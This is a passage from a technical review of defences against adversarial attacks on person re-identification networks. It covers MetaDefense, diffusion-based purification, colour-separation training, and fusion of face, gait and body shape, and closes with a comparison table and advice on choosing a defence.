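The good results against transferred noise are also limited, because the Furthest-Negative Attack is not designed to transfer. Bian and colleagues designed their attribute attack to transfer. Against an adversarially trained ResNet and two defences that process the image, it cut mAP by an average of 61.1%.

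### MetaDefense

Yang and colleagues trained a network against their own attack, which combines a colour map with a fixed noise pattern. Their method, MetaDefense, updates the network but not the attack. Each batch contains ordinary images and attacked copies of half of them. The updates use the same meta-learning scheme as the attack, including the artificial people from PersonX.

They also trained versions on only the colour map or only the noise. The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 with ε = 8 for IDE, their ResNet-50 identity classifier. Training did not include the attacks in the last three rows.

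| Attack on the queries | Ordinary network | Trained on the colour map | Trained on noise | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| Colour map | 24.2 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 55.1 |
| Fixed noise | 0.1 | 24.1 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Colour map and noise | 0.1 | 8.7 | 35.6 | 43.1 |
| Mis-ranking attack | 25.9 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| Self metric attack | 0.0 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
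| Another fixed noise pattern | 4.5 | 33.8 | 58.3 | 64.5 |

Training on noise protected the network from the colour map slightly better than training on the colour map did. On DukeMTMC-reID the two were about equal, at 51.2% and 52.2%. Training on the colour map gave much weaker protection from noise. If sensitivity to colour were the main weakness, colour-only training should have helped more. Colour-only training worked well against the mis-ranking attack, but so did every other version.

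Adding the colour map to the noise still raised accuracy by 7.5 points under the combined attack and by 5 points under the self metric attack, with no loss on ordinary images. The variety of the training attacks may matter as much as the colour.

Without an attack, mAP fell by 2.7 points on Market-1501, far less than with the method of Zhou and colleagues, but by 10.5 points on DukeMTMC-reID. Meta-learning also raised training time from 31 to 271 seconds per round. But rank-1 accuracy under the combined attack was 43.1%, compared with 16.8% for the same training without meta-learning or artificial people.

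These figures probably overstate the protection. Yang and colleagues appear to have prepared the test attacks on ordinary networks, so an attacker with access to the defended network could do more damage. The combined attack prepared on IDE was also used in training, so the network may partly have learned to ignore a particular pattern. With a combined attack prepared on PCB, the defended network's rank-1 accuracy was only 21.2%, although PCB's attack did less damage to the ordinary network than IDE's did.

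The protection also drops sharply once the perturbation exceeds the size used in training. The network was trained at ε = 8, and its rank-1 accuracy under the combined attack was 68.6% at ε = 4, 43.1% at ε = 8 and 4.5% at ε = 12. An attacker willing to make slightly more visible changes would defeat it.

### Cleaning the image before matching

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image without changing the re-identification network. A diffusion model adds random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then reconstructs a clean image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *IntensPure* that existing methods of this kind make ordinary searches less accurate. Purifying unattacked queries lowered rank-1 accuracy by 14.11 points, presumably because the reconstruction loses small details that distinguish one person from another.

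Their method therefore estimates the strength of the attack first and leaves unattacked images unchanged. It checks whether the top ten results resemble one another and whether they share the query's attributes. An attack on matching hardly affected a second network that recognised attributes, so a mismatch between the query's attributes and those of the results suggests an attack.

Lee and colleagues also measured which part of the noise lowers accuracy most. They wrote each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat average to the finest checkerboard, and swapped in the attacked values one pattern at a time. Replacing the 58 finest patterns had little effect on accuracy, but replacing the last six, the broadest, caused a large drop. This helps to explain why median smoothing fails, since it removes only fine noise. The result fits less well with the gains that Gong and colleagues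 got from shrinking images, though their attack used a smaller bound. Broad patterns can be shifts in brightness or in colour, and the test does not show which matters more.

The estimator depends on the attacker not knowing about the attribute network. An attacker who knew about it could make the query match a stranger in similar clothes, and the attributes would then agree.

### Separating colour from identity

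Work on clothes-changing re-identification tries to make networks ignore clothing, which could also make them less vulnerable to attack if the colour explanation is right. In *Colors See Colors Ignore*, Pathak and Rawat (2025) try to make a network ignore colour without using clothing labels. They start from a large transformer, EVA-02, which represents an image as one token per patch plus an identity token that gathers information for matching. They add a colour token and train it to predict the image's colour histogram.

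A further loss keeps the identity embedding f_ID at right angles to the colour embedding f_C:

L = |f_C · f_ID| / (‖f_C‖ ‖f_ID‖)

Pathak and Rawat measure the overlap between the identity and colour embeddings as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 24/25 = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). In an ordinary transformer, all tokens exchange information, so colour could leak into the identity token. Pathak and Rawat therefore run the exchange twice, once without the colour token and once without the identity token, and average the results for the patches. Matching uses only the identity embedding.

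On LTCC, a dataset of people in different outfits, rank-1 accuracy with changed clothes rose from 44.9% to 47.8%. On PRCC it rose from 61.6% to 66.2%, while accuracy in the same clothes stayed at 100%. The method increased the number of parameters by 2.8% and computation by 4.4%. Training the extra token on clothing labels instead of colour gave 46.3% on LTCC, so the colour histogram was at least as useful as hand-made labels.

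Training with greyscale images, a more obvious way to discourage reliance on colour, lowered accuracy on LTCC to 38.3%. Pathak and Rawat suggest that greyscale images are too different from the colour images on which the transformer was pre-trained. The drop in accuracy does not necessarily conflict with the gains Gong and colleagues found from turning only 5% of training images grey, because their tests used smaller networks and people who did not change clothes.

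It is unclear how much colour information training removes from the identity embedding. Suppose two numbers, r and g, describe an image's colours. The colour embedding could be (r, g, 0, 0) and the identity embedding (0, 0, r, g). These embeddings are at right angles for every image, so the loss is zero, yet the identity embedding contains all the colour information. Pathak and Rawat report that some of their model's remaining errors involve rare colours such as yellow and red, which suggests that it still uses colour. They do not report results on greyscale or recoloured test images.

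*DIFFER* (Liang and Rawat, 2025) uses a training objective that should be harder to satisfy in this way. A vision-language model describes each person's build and age separately from their clothes and hair. Small linear layers are then trained to match the image embedding to the clothing description, while the main network is trained to make them fail. A linear layer could read colour from (0, 0, r, g) as easily as from (r, g, 0, 0), so training would push the network to remove colour. The method raised rank-1 accuracy by 3.6 points on LTCC and 3.4 on PRCC.

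Neither method seems to have been tested under attack in published work. The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose transferred attack cut the rank-1 accuracy of a model trained on DeepChange from 28.4% to 2.6%. That model had learned from people who change clothes but had no special mechanism for removing colour.

Attacking EVA-02 with and without the colour token, with new noise prepared for each version, would help test the colour explanation. If that explanation is right, the version with the token should need a larger perturbation for the same damage.

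### Gait, body shape and face

A system could also depend less on clothing by using other cues. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes FarSight, which combines face, gait and body shape in video taken from far away or from above. *Researchers develop biometric system that identifies people beyond the face* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that FarSight did best when it used all three. The tests used BRIAR, a collection with over 350,000 images and 1,300 hours of video of 1,055 people.

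*A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) notes that face recognition works less well at long range and from steep angles, and that gait models work less well when clothing or posture changes. Gait recognition also needs video, so it cannot be used on the single crops in Market-1501.

Most gait models work from silhouettes rather than colour images, but software has to extract the silhouettes from colour video first. *RobustGait* (2025) compared four extraction models and found that the choice affects both recognition accuracy and robustness, so an attack on colour that disturbs the extraction can also affect the gait model.

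Gait models are also vulnerable to direct attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition*, used a generator to make realistic false silhouettes or frames and placed a few of them in a sequence. Accuracy fell sharply when they altered one frame in 40, or one every 1.6 seconds at 25 frames per second.

Combining cues helps only if a successful attack on one of them cannot decide the result. Suppose that a system scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on appearance, face and gait, and an attacker controls appearance alone:

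| Candidate | Appearance, attacked | Face | Gait | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Stranger | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The mean of the three scores ranks the stranger first, while the median ranks the right person first. One score can never push the median of three outside the range of the other two. But the median loses some accuracy in ordinary use because it ignores how strong the best cue is.

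*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found the same weakness in real systems for recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment. The models combined three kinds of input and were not inherently robust when an attacker altered one. Training the fusion component to detect the input that disagreed with the others improved robustness without lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. This defence has not been shown to work for re-identification, where face, gait and appearance often come from the same video, so one perturbation could affect all of them.

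Text is another possible cue, since some systems search for a person from a written description. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attack such systems in *R^2TUA* and describe their robustness as largely unexplored.

Extra cues also have a social drawback: a system that uses face, gait and body shape can follow people who have covered their faces, perhaps for good reason. Biometric Update points out that most law and public debate on biometric surveillance concerns faces and often does not clearly cover gait or body shape.

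### Comparing the defences

The results below come from different networks and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. The figures are for Market-1501 unless the table states otherwise. The joint defence, from Gong and colleagues, combines altered-colour training with resizing.

| Defence | Attack tested | Rank-1 under attack, undefended → defended | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Adaptive attack |
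|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction and median smoothing | Furthest-Negative Attack, ε = 8 | 0.2 → 2.1 | mAP −1.3 | Hardly needed, as a standard attack defeats it |
| Standard adversarial training | Furthest-Negative Attack, ε = 8 | 0.2 → 18.1 | mAP −8.8 | White-box, 16 steps |
| Adversarial training with Zhou and colleagues' additions | Furthest-Negative Attack, ε = 8 | 0.2 → 55.2 | mAP −10.0 | White-box, 16 steps |
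| MetaDefense | Colour map and noise, ε = 8 | 0.1 → 43.1 | mAP −2.7 | None reported |
| Joint defence | Local transformation attack, ε = 5 | 13.3 → 56.5 | mAP −1.9 | None through the resizing |
| Purification (IntensPure) | Several metric attacks | Better than earlier defences | Cleaning every image cost 14.1 points of rank-1 | Assumes a hidden estimator |
| Colour separation | None | – | LTCC, changed clothes: rank-1 +2.9 | None |
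| Face, gait and body shape | None on the whole system | – | Better on BRIAR | None |

The joint defence and MetaDefense appear to protect well for a loss of only two or three points of mAP, but their tests gave the attacker less than full knowledge. Adversarial training has the largest measured loss, but it also faced the hardest test in the table. Part of the apparent advantage of the other two defences may therefore disappear under a proper adaptive attack.

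### Choosing a defence

The choice of defence depends first on whether an attacker could alter stored images. If attackers can only change what the camera sees, resistance to pixel noise is a poor guide, and none of the tests in the table used printed clothing. Protecting the image store and keeping the network's parameters private would not reduce accuracy, and would force an outsider to rely on attacks developed on other networks.

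If altered images are a real possibility, adversarial training with attacks on distances is the best-supported defence to start with. The plain version provided nearly all the protection in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so it makes sense to tune its batch size before adding other parts. Colour shifts are worth adding to the noise, as in MetaDefense, but should not replace it. Accuracy fell much more on MSMT17 than on Market-1501, so operators should measure the loss on footage from their own cameras.

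Smoothing and resizing are reasonable additional defences as long as nobody relies on them alone. Colour separation is worth using when people change clothes, as its developers intended, but its value against attackers is unknown.

Any claim of robustness should come with results at several perturbation bounds, including some larger than the one used in training, because MetaDefense lost almost all its protection between ε = 8 and ε = 12. The attacker in those tests should have access to the finished system, including every processing step and extra network.
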